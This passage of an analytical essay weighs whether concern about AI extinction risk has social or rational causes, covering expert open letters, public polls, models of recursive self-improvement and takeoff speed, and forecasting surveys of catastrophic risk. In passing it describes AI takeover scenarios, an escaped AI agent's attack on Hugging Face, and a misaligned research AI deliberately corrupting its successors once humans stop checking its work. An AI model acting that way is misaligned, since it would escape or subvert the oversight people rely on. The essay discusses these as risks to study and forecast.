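In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepted that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they rarely notice. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both think that human minds aren't unique and that AI will greatly shape the future. Brennan denied that they therefore follow one ideology, since plenty of people worry about AI without wanting to enhance humans or settle space. Longtermists have a strong reason to care about climate change, which Ord thinks has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing extinction, but they put AI ahead of it because they think AI is more likely to kill everyone. Brennan concluded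 that the real disagreement with Torres is about facts.

Brennan is right that where an idea came from can't settle whether AI is dangerous. Gebru and Torres's critique is more useful for deciding how much to trust apparent agreement. If Yudkowsky and Andreessen both got the belief that AI will transform everything from the same books and conversations, their agreement is little more evidence for it than one person's opinion.

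### The cult charge and the astronomer test

In 2012, one commenter proposed telling a doomsday cult from a reasonable worry by looking at who is worried. By this test, worry that a meteorite will hit the Earth is astronomy if top astronomers share it, but a doomsday cult, "or at very best, a vague doomsday cult", if nearly all the worriers are non-astronomers. Asked whether the US government would become a cult by worrying about meteorites, the commenter said it would if it worried more than astronomers did. For AI, the commenter considered the relevant experts to be people who had built things that worked, such as self-driving cars or speech recognition.

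In a rough calculation, the same commenter started with a 10% chance that a group promising salvation from doomsday isn't a cult, then lowered it for each of the founder's suspicious features, such as his lack of academic credentials, his lack of notable achievements and his extreme beliefs. But these features overlap, because someone who never went to university is also less likely to have the achievements that academics recognise. The lack of achievements therefore adds little evidence once the lack of credentials has been counted.

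Other participants defended the group. One checked it against the sociologist John Lofland's seven conditions for joining a doomsday cult and found that at most three applied, two of which would fit almost any group with an unusual concern. Another noted that the institute avoided predicting specific dates. Shulman told Dai that some cults probably expect doom without settling on one form of it, and treat everything in the news as a possible sign. If so, worrying about more kinds of disaster wouldn't have cleared the group of suspicion.

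The astronomer test was harder to answer. A reply in the thread pointed out that the leading AI textbook already mentioned friendly AI, but few prominent AI researchers were publicly worried in 2012. The commenter thought they had good reason to be calm, because they could see AI getting better at solving problems within a mathematical model but saw no sign that this would make it want anything in the real world.

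Critics still argue that the focus on AI has social rather than rational causes. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) responds to newspaper and journal articles from the previous year. In one of them, critics said that claims about AI sounded "closer to a religion than research" and accused those who made them of obsessing over one catastrophe at the expense of others. By then, however, many AI experts had become worried too. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and the heads of the main AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for research behind modern AI, both signed. LeCun rejects the idea that AI poses such a risk.

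In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. The automated research that concerned them is very close to the recursive self-improvement that LessWrong users were discussing in 2012.

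The commenter had asked for cases where the astronomer test failed badly, and this may be one. The test classed a group as a probable cult, but within about a decade many leading experts came to share that group's main worry. The experts could still be wrong. The test also compares strength of belief, and Yudkowsky and Soares remain far more certain than most. Soares says experts are split between those who put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2–20% and those who put it above 90%.

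Neither document answers Dai's question, because neither ranks AI above the other dangers, and the 2026 letter doesn't even mention them.

### How much the signatures add

A thousand signatures are strong evidence only if the signatories made up their minds separately. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to sign a warning if the danger is real. Ten experts who reached their conclusions independently would multiply the odds that the danger is real by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If nine of them signed only because they trusted the tenth, the ten signatures would only double the odds.

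The people building AI are not independent of the people who first worried about it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Some employees went from student clubs to AI companies, the route Ahmed and colleagues describe. Hinton and Bengio had made their careers in academic computer science, and Hinton said recent progress in AI had changed his mind. Their signatures are therefore better evidence than those of people who joined a company because they already feared AI.

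In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports a count of signatures by company on the day the letter appeared. At Anthropic, 546 of 5,567 employees had signed (9.8%), compared with 350 of 10,473 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 of 10,219 at Google and DeepMind (1.9%). The staff numbers came from LinkedIn, so the percentages are approximate. Engineers at all three build similar systems and see similar evidence, yet Anthropic's rate was about five times Google's. Culture and recruitment probably explain much of this gap. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and its chief executive signed the letter. About 96% of employees at the three companies hadn't signed, though some of them may share the concern.

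We also can't tell from the signatures how many employees fear extinction. Mowshowitz, who strongly supported the letter, thought it was right to leave out the full scale of the danger so that more people could sign. Soares thought the letter had been softened too much. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's problems with escaping AI agents or the replacement of humanity.

Commercial interest is another possible cause. Warnings about powerful AI advertise how powerful a company's products are, and rules on AI could burden smaller competitors. But a slowdown would cost the leading companies a lot of money, so it isn't obvious whether they would benefit overall from encouraging concern about AI. Employees who own shares have the same mixed incentives.

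The letter's timing is a better reason to take it seriously. Metz and Ghaffary note in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that it came days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman told an interviewer that this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios, and he later said that the world might have to pace AI development. He changed his mind because of a failure of control that wouldn't have happened if OpenAI's safeguards had worked. This is the right kind of cause under the test for debunking, although an escaped agent is only weak evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

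### What everyone else fears

AI doesn't dominate outside this community. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people in the UK to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years, without giving them a list. An estimated 58% of British adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and only 9% AI. In a 2023 YouGov poll of Americans, AI ranked fifth of nine possible causes of extinction by the share of people at least somewhat concerned. Nuclear weapons and world war tied for first at 66%, followed by a pandemic at 53% and climate change at 52%.

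These rankings also have social causes. In January 2022, 43% of Britons named nuclear war among the most likely causes of extinction. After Russia invaded Ukraine, YouGov found that the share had risen to 61%, while the other answers barely changed. The invasion made nuclear war more likely, so the increased concern was reasonable, but it also kept nuclear war in the news. Dangers that rarely make the news might rank low even if they are serious.

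Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered American voters. 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI off their list. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that campaigners would do better to talk about jobs, relationships and mental health than about extinction. These findings make it less likely that campaigners talk about extinction because it wins support.

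AI experts don't agree on a single danger either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts picked the three that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030 from 24 kinds of AI risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5%. The five-year limit gives less weight to dangers that may take longer to arrive, so the survey doesn't show that the experts dismiss superintelligence.

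Many critics fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK. Some participants read five headlines about existential risks from AI, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. All then rated the different risks.

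The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than existential ones whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests distraction, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such effect.

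A foundation that gives a million dollars to one problem can't give the same million to another, whereas reading five headlines requires no such trade-off. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes a similar distinction, noting that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds most steps of the distraction argument doubtful. For instance, it argues that ChatGPT's success explains the investment boom more simply than warnings about extinction do. It accepts that abstract talk about future systems could cause some distraction if speakers also play down present harms.

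## How fast AI would take off, and whether the priority depends on it

The idea of a fast takeoff depends on an argument that others can check, whatever first drew people to it. In 1965 I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could therefore design better machines, which could design better ones still, and he thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Economists and philosophers have since questioned this argument, mainly because each new machine might be a smaller improvement than the one before.

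### When each improvement speeds up the next

People who model recursive self-improvement often start from one equation:

dI/dt = c × I^r

Here, I is the capability of the best AI, t is time in years, and dI/dt is how fast capability grows. The constant c sets the speed at the start, and r is the return on reinvested capability. If r is 1, an AI that is twice as capable makes progress twice as fast. If r is 0.5, it makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, and if r is 1.2, about 2.3 times.

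Suppose capability is 1 at the start and c is 1 a year:

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 9 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 12.25 | 148 | infinite |

The middle column shows ordinary exponential growth. In the last column, capability goes to infinity at exactly five years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. Something will stop the growth before that point, but the equation could still describe the growth well until it stops.

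After one year, the three cases are too close to tell apart with a rough measure of capability. By the fourth year, the third is hundreds of times ahead of the first. Early data may therefore be little help in identifying which kind of growth is under way.

An r above 1 doesn't guarantee a takeoff within days or weeks, either. With r at 1.2, capability takes about eight months to double at first, and still takes 47 days to double after growing 3,125-fold. A faster takeoff would need a much larger r or c. If c were 100 instead of 1, for example, the five years would shrink to 18 days.

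Ord's main objection is that the equation treats improvement as continuous, as if an AI could use each discovery immediately. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, capability can't reach infinity in a finite time, however much each cycle adds, though it can still grow faster than exponentially.

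He illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AIs work on doubling the speed of the chips they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one because they now think twice as fast, the third takes six months, and so on, which gives infinitely many doublings within four years. This requires the doubling time to become arbitrarily short, which Ord thinks is highly unlikely.

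The minimum time needed to train and test a new system also limits foom. If it takes a month, an AI can't produce even one successor within days. The whole jump in capability would have to come in a single generation, or the AI would have to improve itself without a long training run, perhaps by rewriting the software around it.

The equation also leaves out computing power, experiments and physical work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If researchers need those experiments to find out which ideas work, a million AI researchers sharing the same computing power might spend most of their time waiting to run them. Economists have tried to measure how far additional researchers can make up for scarce computing power, but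 the results so far are inconclusive.

Physical work is slower still, since people need years to build a chip factory, while an AI can rewrite a program in minutes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that better AI can improve research, and research can improve AI, without ever causing runaway growth.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about foom in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, and again in person in 2011. Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive this century and make the economy grow far faster. They disagreed about whether one system would leave everyone else behind.

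Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights into how minds work to matter much more than hardware. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. AI projects at the time had little in common, so he thought that an improvement to one would rarely help another and that the first system to improve itself would keep the gains. He thought a "brain in a box in a basement" could outthink humanity within weeks or hours.

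Hanson expected many small innovations, none of them decisive. He argued that new technologies start out in many forms and then settle on a standard design, after which everyone can use everyone else's improvements. He thought the whole economy would improve together, because no single AI could do all the work. He had earlier predicted that a world economy with machine intelligence would double in size every one to twelve months. At one doubling a month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so Hanson's alternative to foom could also be extremely fast.

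*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later LessWrong post, reviews predictions from the debate that can now be checked and sides with Yudkowsky on two. He dismissed Cyc, a huge hand-entered database of facts that Hanson found promising, and he expected AI to arrive before uploads.

Hanson did better on the questions closest to foom. AI research has settled on neural networks, mostly of a single design, and improvements made for one purpose often help with many others. Progress also needed enormous computing power, and the amount used by the largest projects doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020. The post concludes that Hanson probably did "a little better", but that other weightings could produce a tie or a clear win for him.

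None of these predictions tests what happens once AI does most AI research, which was the point of the debate. The importance of computing power only partly supports Hanson. It makes a takeoff from a small project in a basement very unlikely, but only a few companies can afford the largest data centres. Ideas have spread as Hanson expected, while the means to use them are much more concentrated than in his picture of a whole economy advancing together.

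### Whether returns keep up with difficulty

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) restated the disagreement as one about the return an AI gets from investing its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. If the return is much smaller than the investment, progress slows to a stop. If it is slightly larger, growth stays roughly exponential, which Yudkowsky took to be Hanson's view. If it is much larger and comes quickly, the result is foom.

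He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, so the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, after other particles had decayed. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to produce that average on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

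The return is 1.0006 in both cases, and only the generation time differs. Ord makes the same point about AI. For an AI, rewriting its own software or taking over more computers would be like the prompt neutrons, while building chip factories would be like the late ones. Yudkowsky stressed that he wasn't claiming AI would behave like uranium. Fermi could stop the reaction in time because he understood neutrons, but nobody understands intelligence nearly as well.

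Yudkowsky turned to evolution for evidence of high returns. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as getting from earlier apes to *Homo erectus*, so intelligence apparently didn't become drastically harder to improve. He admitted that this argument was oversimplified. The evidence is also indirect, because a problem that was easy for natural selection could be hard for engineers.

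In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad granted that AI might approach human intelligence, but denied that its growth would then keep accelerating until it was orders of magnitude smarter than people. He argued that good ideas get harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He also pointed to bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't speed up, the whole process is only ten times faster.

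Thorstad also objected to an argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom treats the speed of progress as design effort divided by difficulty. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence, and difficulty falls in proportion to it, then:

speed = I ÷ (1/I) = I²

This is the earlier equation with r equal to 2. Bostrom suggested that difficulty might fall like this because computers had kept doubling in power with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replied that the effort wasn't constant. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, and the research needed to keep that up rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

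Thorstad is right about this step in Bostrom's argument, but his figures do less damage to the general idea of an intelligence explosion. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 is a rise of roughly three million times, while research effort rose eighteen times. If AI programs had been doing the research, and their number had grown with the available computing power, they could have supplied the extra effort many times over, though they would still have had to wait for the factories. Diminishing returns end an explosion only if problems get harder faster than the supply of researchers grows.

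His last objection was that huge increases in computing power had produced only linear gains at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. He invited believers to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grew exponentially, and said nobody had. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has since proposed one that might qualify. It estimates the length of task an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. But doing longer tasks isn't the same as being more intelligent, and companies' spending on computers was also growing exponentially.

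A takeover might also need much less growth than the hypothesis Thorstad attacks predicts. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves whatever it is good at improving and then stalls on the rest. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Such a spurt could end long before AI was a thousand times smarter than people and still leave AI too capable for people to control.

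### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 adds

AI companies now use their own systems to do research, so some of these quantities can be estimated from data. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a software loop, in which AI improves algorithms and data, from slower loops that depend on better chips and more chip factories. The software loop could produce the fastest takeoff because it needs no new hardware.

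In 2025, researchers at Forethought, a small institute in Oxford, estimated how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. They also called this number r, but it is a ratio and not the exponent in the earlier equation. Ord's paper shows how they are related:

exponent = 1 + λ − β, while ratio = λ ÷ β

Here λ is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work, and β is higher when the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster. Both the exponent and the ratio exceed 1 when λ is larger than β, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but they imply different speeds. With invented values of 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for β, the ratio is 1.2 but the exponent is only 1.1. Using 1.1 in the earlier example moves the point of infinite growth from five years away to ten.

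Forethought's central estimate of the ratio was about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both progress fizzling out and an explosion. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, who worked on these estimates, thought there was a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Both would be extraordinary, but slower than a takeoff within days.

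In September 2026 Anthropic published an index according to which Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, on the website of the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes work that AI "leads" as work it completes with only high-level supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact number may be unreliable.

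In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. The two findings are consistent. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their usual speed, research would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. For the pace to double, AI would have to do at least half the work, unless it also helped people with their share.

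Cunningham and colleagues tried more carefully to work out whether the loop can sustain itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. On their figures, each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If each point made research about 15% more productive, a doubling of software efficiency would roughly double research productivity, just enough to produce the next doubling in the same time. Above 15%, each doubling would take less time than the last, even without more people or computers.

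Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers had reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is roughly 4. To reach 15% per point, the gain would have had to be about ninefold. They concluded that the loops are "not currently strong enough" but seem to be getting stronger.

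This conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that software efficiency triples every year, but they also list an estimate that it rises tenfold. With that figure, the threshold falls to about 7%, so a return of 9% would be enough. But they also think the engineers' fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the real gain was twofold, the return would be only about 4% a point, which is too low under either efficiency estimate. The loop is therefore probably not sustaining itself yet, but nobody should be very confident of that until companies publish better data.

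*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) considers what might happen later. In its simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of research in other fields, and growth goes to infinity within six years. This doesn't conflict with Cunningham's paper, which the economist Basil Halperin also worked on, because a loop that is too weak while people do most of the research could become strong enough once AI does all of it.

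Runaway growth could also happen without any single company pulling ahead. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several organisations that share improvements and finds that together they can sustain accelerating progress even when none could do so alone. This would be closer to Hanson's collective explosion than to Yudkowsky's single winner. In the same model, AI self-improvement can become self-sustaining before anyone can see progress accelerate, much as the columns in the first table look alike after a year.

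On 28 September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others published a paper warning that governments should prepare for an intelligence explosion, meaning years of progress in months or less. They argued that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and that automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more. According to GovAI's summary, preliminary evidence suggests that this could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that Hinton and his co-authors still called the explosion uncertain, and said that hardware limits, incomplete automation or diminishing returns might prevent it.

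In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) wrote that he reluctantly expected AI to take over AI research from end to end, and gave a 60% chance that some AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters whether effective computing power, which combines better software with more hardware, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. These forecasts are compatible with Clark's, since an AI could build its successor without tripling the rate of progress, but Clark expects automation much sooner than most people did in 2025.

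More data may not resolve the disagreement. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to speed up or level off. People who expect it to level off think research depends on things AI can't easily supply, such as judgement or experiments. They can accept that Claude leads 26% of the work and still expect the remaining work to slow progress. Nothing published so far shows that human-level AI would become superhuman within days, but a takeoff over months is now a serious possibility.

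### Which arguments need a fast takeoff

If takeoff took several years instead, the finality argument would mostly still hold. An AI that gained control of the world over ten years could prevent people from recovering just as well as one that did it in ten days. Ord adds that a mistake could also become permanent if a single misaligned AI working on AI research deliberately corrupted all its successors. That AI wouldn't need to act quickly if people had stopped checking its work.

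Part of the leverage argument also holds under a slow takeoff. An aligned superintelligence that took years to develop could still help prevent wars and pandemics, though people would have to survive without its help for longer. But if AI improved gradually across many companies, one careful team would have much less influence over the outcome.

The argument that there will be no warnings is much weaker if takeoff is slow. People would see AI systems fail while they were still too weak to take over, and would have time to study the failures and change the rules. The alarm over the attack on Hugging Face is an early example. Ord warns that in a fast takeoff, each new model might be so much more capable than the last that society would never get to learn from systems of intermediate ability.

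Warnings help only if people can act on them in time. Cunningham and colleagues point out that laws, regulators and democratic procedures might lag behind if AI capabilities accelerate rapidly. A takeoff could last for years and still be too fast for them. If a law takes three years to pass and capability doubles every eight months, AI will be about 23 times as capable by the time it passes. Soares and Yudkowsky's concern that a fix for weak systems might fail on strong ones would also apply to a takeoff that lasted years.

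The idea that one team could gain a decisive lead depends most on speed. Suppose two companies follow the same path in the first table, with one three months ahead. When r is 1, the leader is always 28% more capable than its rival. When r is 0.5, its advantage shrinks to 8% by four years and nine months. But when r is 1.2, the leader is 32 times as capable by then. A small lead in time could therefore become decisive, as Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors fear. This assumes that the rival can't copy or steal the leader's improvements, and Hanson's successful predictions are a reason to doubt that.

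Physical limits weaken the idea further, because a sudden leap in intelligence could lead to a gradual takeover. Without something like molecular nanotechnology, even an AI that became superhuman overnight would need human labor for years.

So the case for working on AI doesn't depend on foom, but much of the case for the Singularity Institute's earlier approach does. If takeoff happens within days, nearly everything depends on technical work finished beforehand. If it takes years, people can also use audits, laws and treaties, as they do against war and pandemics. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists decisions that would be hard to reverse, and these are a reason to begin that work early even if nobody expects a takeoff within days.

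### From sudden takeover to gradual takeover, and partly back

Dai argued in 2012 that losing the future slowly was just as worrying as losing it suddenly. Others later put more weight on slower scenarios. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that AI would probably transform the economy before anyone built a superintelligence, because people would already be using slightly worse systems. He expected the world economy to double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. That would still be far faster than any growth in history, but people would notice. A year later, in *What failure looks like*, he described how people might gradually lose control to systems that pursued easily measured goals, such as reducing reported crime, instead of what people really wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) went further, with an account in which no AI had to seize power.

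Fears of a fast takeoff have partly returned since AI systems became useful to the people who build them. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, argued that automating AI research alone would be enough to cause an intelligence explosion. This answers people who expect a slow takeoff because robots and ordinary businesses will take decades to change, but not those who think AI research itself will run short of computing power.

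The new version keeps Good's feedback loop but drops much of what Yudkowsky defended in 2008. The AI runs in a company's data centres rather than a basement, it needs enormous computing power, and the dangerous period lasts months instead of hours. Yudkowsky imagined a project that no inspector would have known about, but governments could in principle detect the new kind in advance, which is why Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors want auditors inside the companies and a limit on how fast capabilities may grow.

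## How likely each catastrophe is, according to forecasters

Forecasters also think the speed of AI progress affects the risk of catastrophe. In mid-2026, the median expert on one panel gave AI a 2% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Researchers have collected estimates like these since 2008, and some surveys ask the same people about AI, war and pandemics.

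Surveys define "catastrophe" differently, which makes their results easy to misread. According to the University of Queensland (2026), the experts who ranked 24 kinds of AI risk in 2026 thought 18 of them had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results if nobody acted to reduce the risks over the next five years. In that survey, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic. The usual threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, which is about 800 times as many deaths.

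### The Oxford survey and Ord's estimates

The informal survey that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used for pandemics took place at a conference in Oxford in July 2008 and also covered other disasters. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results. The median estimates of the probability of human extinction before 2100 were 5% from nanotechnological weapons, 5% from superintelligent AI, 4% from all wars, 2% from an engineered pandemic, 1% from nuclear war and 19% from any cause.

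Nuclear war made up only a quarter of the figure for all wars, so participants seem to have agreed with Shulman that a war would need newer weapons to kill everyone. Participants could have counted a war fought with nanotechnology under two headings, so adding the figures together may count some risks twice.

The order was very different for disasters that kill at least a billion people. All wars combined came first at 30%, followed by nuclear war, engineered pandemics and nanotechnological weapons at 10% each, and AI at 5%. The AI figure was the same for extinction, which would make sense if any AI that killed a billion people went on to kill everyone.

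Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, though some respondents may have meant that the chance was zero. People also tend to overestimate dangers that are easy to imagine, and to give a higher total probability when a list splits one danger into several.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following hundred years at 10% from AI, 3.3% from engineered pandemics, 0.1% from nuclear war and 0.01% from natural pandemics. These are one person's judgements, and they cover more than extinction, so they aren't directly comparable with the Oxford figures.

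### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get better estimates by having forecasters debate each other. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read what another team had written. They could revise their forecasts at each stage. The institute gave prizes for good written arguments as well as for accuracy.

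The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to score forecasts, and it couldn't reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction. For dates after 2030, it therefore used "reciprocal scoring". Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who predicted this best got the highest scores. Suppose the superforecasters' median was 0.4% and the experts' was 3%. Someone who had guessed 0.5% and 2% would beat someone who had guessed 5% and 10%. The institute hoped that people who were good at this would also be good at forecasting distant events. But if nearly everyone makes the same mistake, the people who expect that mistake score well.

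Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster thought that, before 2100, AI had a 2.13% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period and a 0.38% chance of causing extinction, which the tournament defined as leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. The corresponding figures for nuclear weapons were 4% and 0.074%. The median AI expert put the chances for AI at 12% and 3%.

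High scorers tended to be less worried. The top fifth of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts, but that group was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so they may simply know what their colleagues think.

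The institute kept questions about pandemics out of the main tournament because it feared that detailed written arguments about how a disease could kill billions might help someone who wanted to cause a pandemic. It asked those questions in separate surveys before and after the tournament, without asking for reasons. In the later survey, the median superforecaster gave engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.01% chance of causing extinction. For natural pathogens, the figures were 1% and 0.0018%.

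These estimates received less scrutiny than those for AI and nuclear war, and very few specialists took part. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biology results, reports that only seven biorisk experts completed the later survey. Those experts put the chance of extinction from pathogens of either kind at about 1%, more than 80 times the superforecasters' figure.

The experts and superforecasters still disagreed after debating. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, interviewed the institute's research director about the final results. The experts as a whole gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the superforecasters gave 9% and 1%.

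### Forecasts from 2026

The institute now collects monthly forecasts from a larger panel, with 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel considered catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes two futures it asked about. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert's chances of a catastrophe caused by AI were:

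| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute also divided each expert's estimate for AI by that expert's estimate for all causes. The median expert attributed about 67% of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

With rapid progress, the experts put the total risk by 2100 at 15%, of which about 5 percentage points come from everything except AI. With slow progress, the total would be nearly 7%. AI would account for 2 points, or 30% of that total, which again leaves about 5 points for everything else. The experts therefore seem to think rapid progress would raise the risk from AI without changing the other risks much. This is a little surprising, since AI might prevent wars and pandemics or help cause them.

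Some of AI's share depends on how experts classify a disaster with several causes. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it was hard to imagine. Others considered war and pandemics large risks even without AI. If an expert counts an engineered pandemic as an AI catastrophe because the attacker used a chatbot, AI's 67% share includes deaths that better masks might have prevented.

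The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. So the superforecasters do take some AI risks seriously, even though their 2022 counterparts thought extinction was very unlikely.

The next survey, in June and July, was about the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports, for example, that experts expect tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. The report gives no new estimates of catastrophic risk.

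In September, the Forecasting Research Institute began asking AI models the same kind of question. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that four leading models gave a median 12.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a median 19% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. The panel's experts had given 5% and 10% when they didn't have to assume any particular speed of progress.

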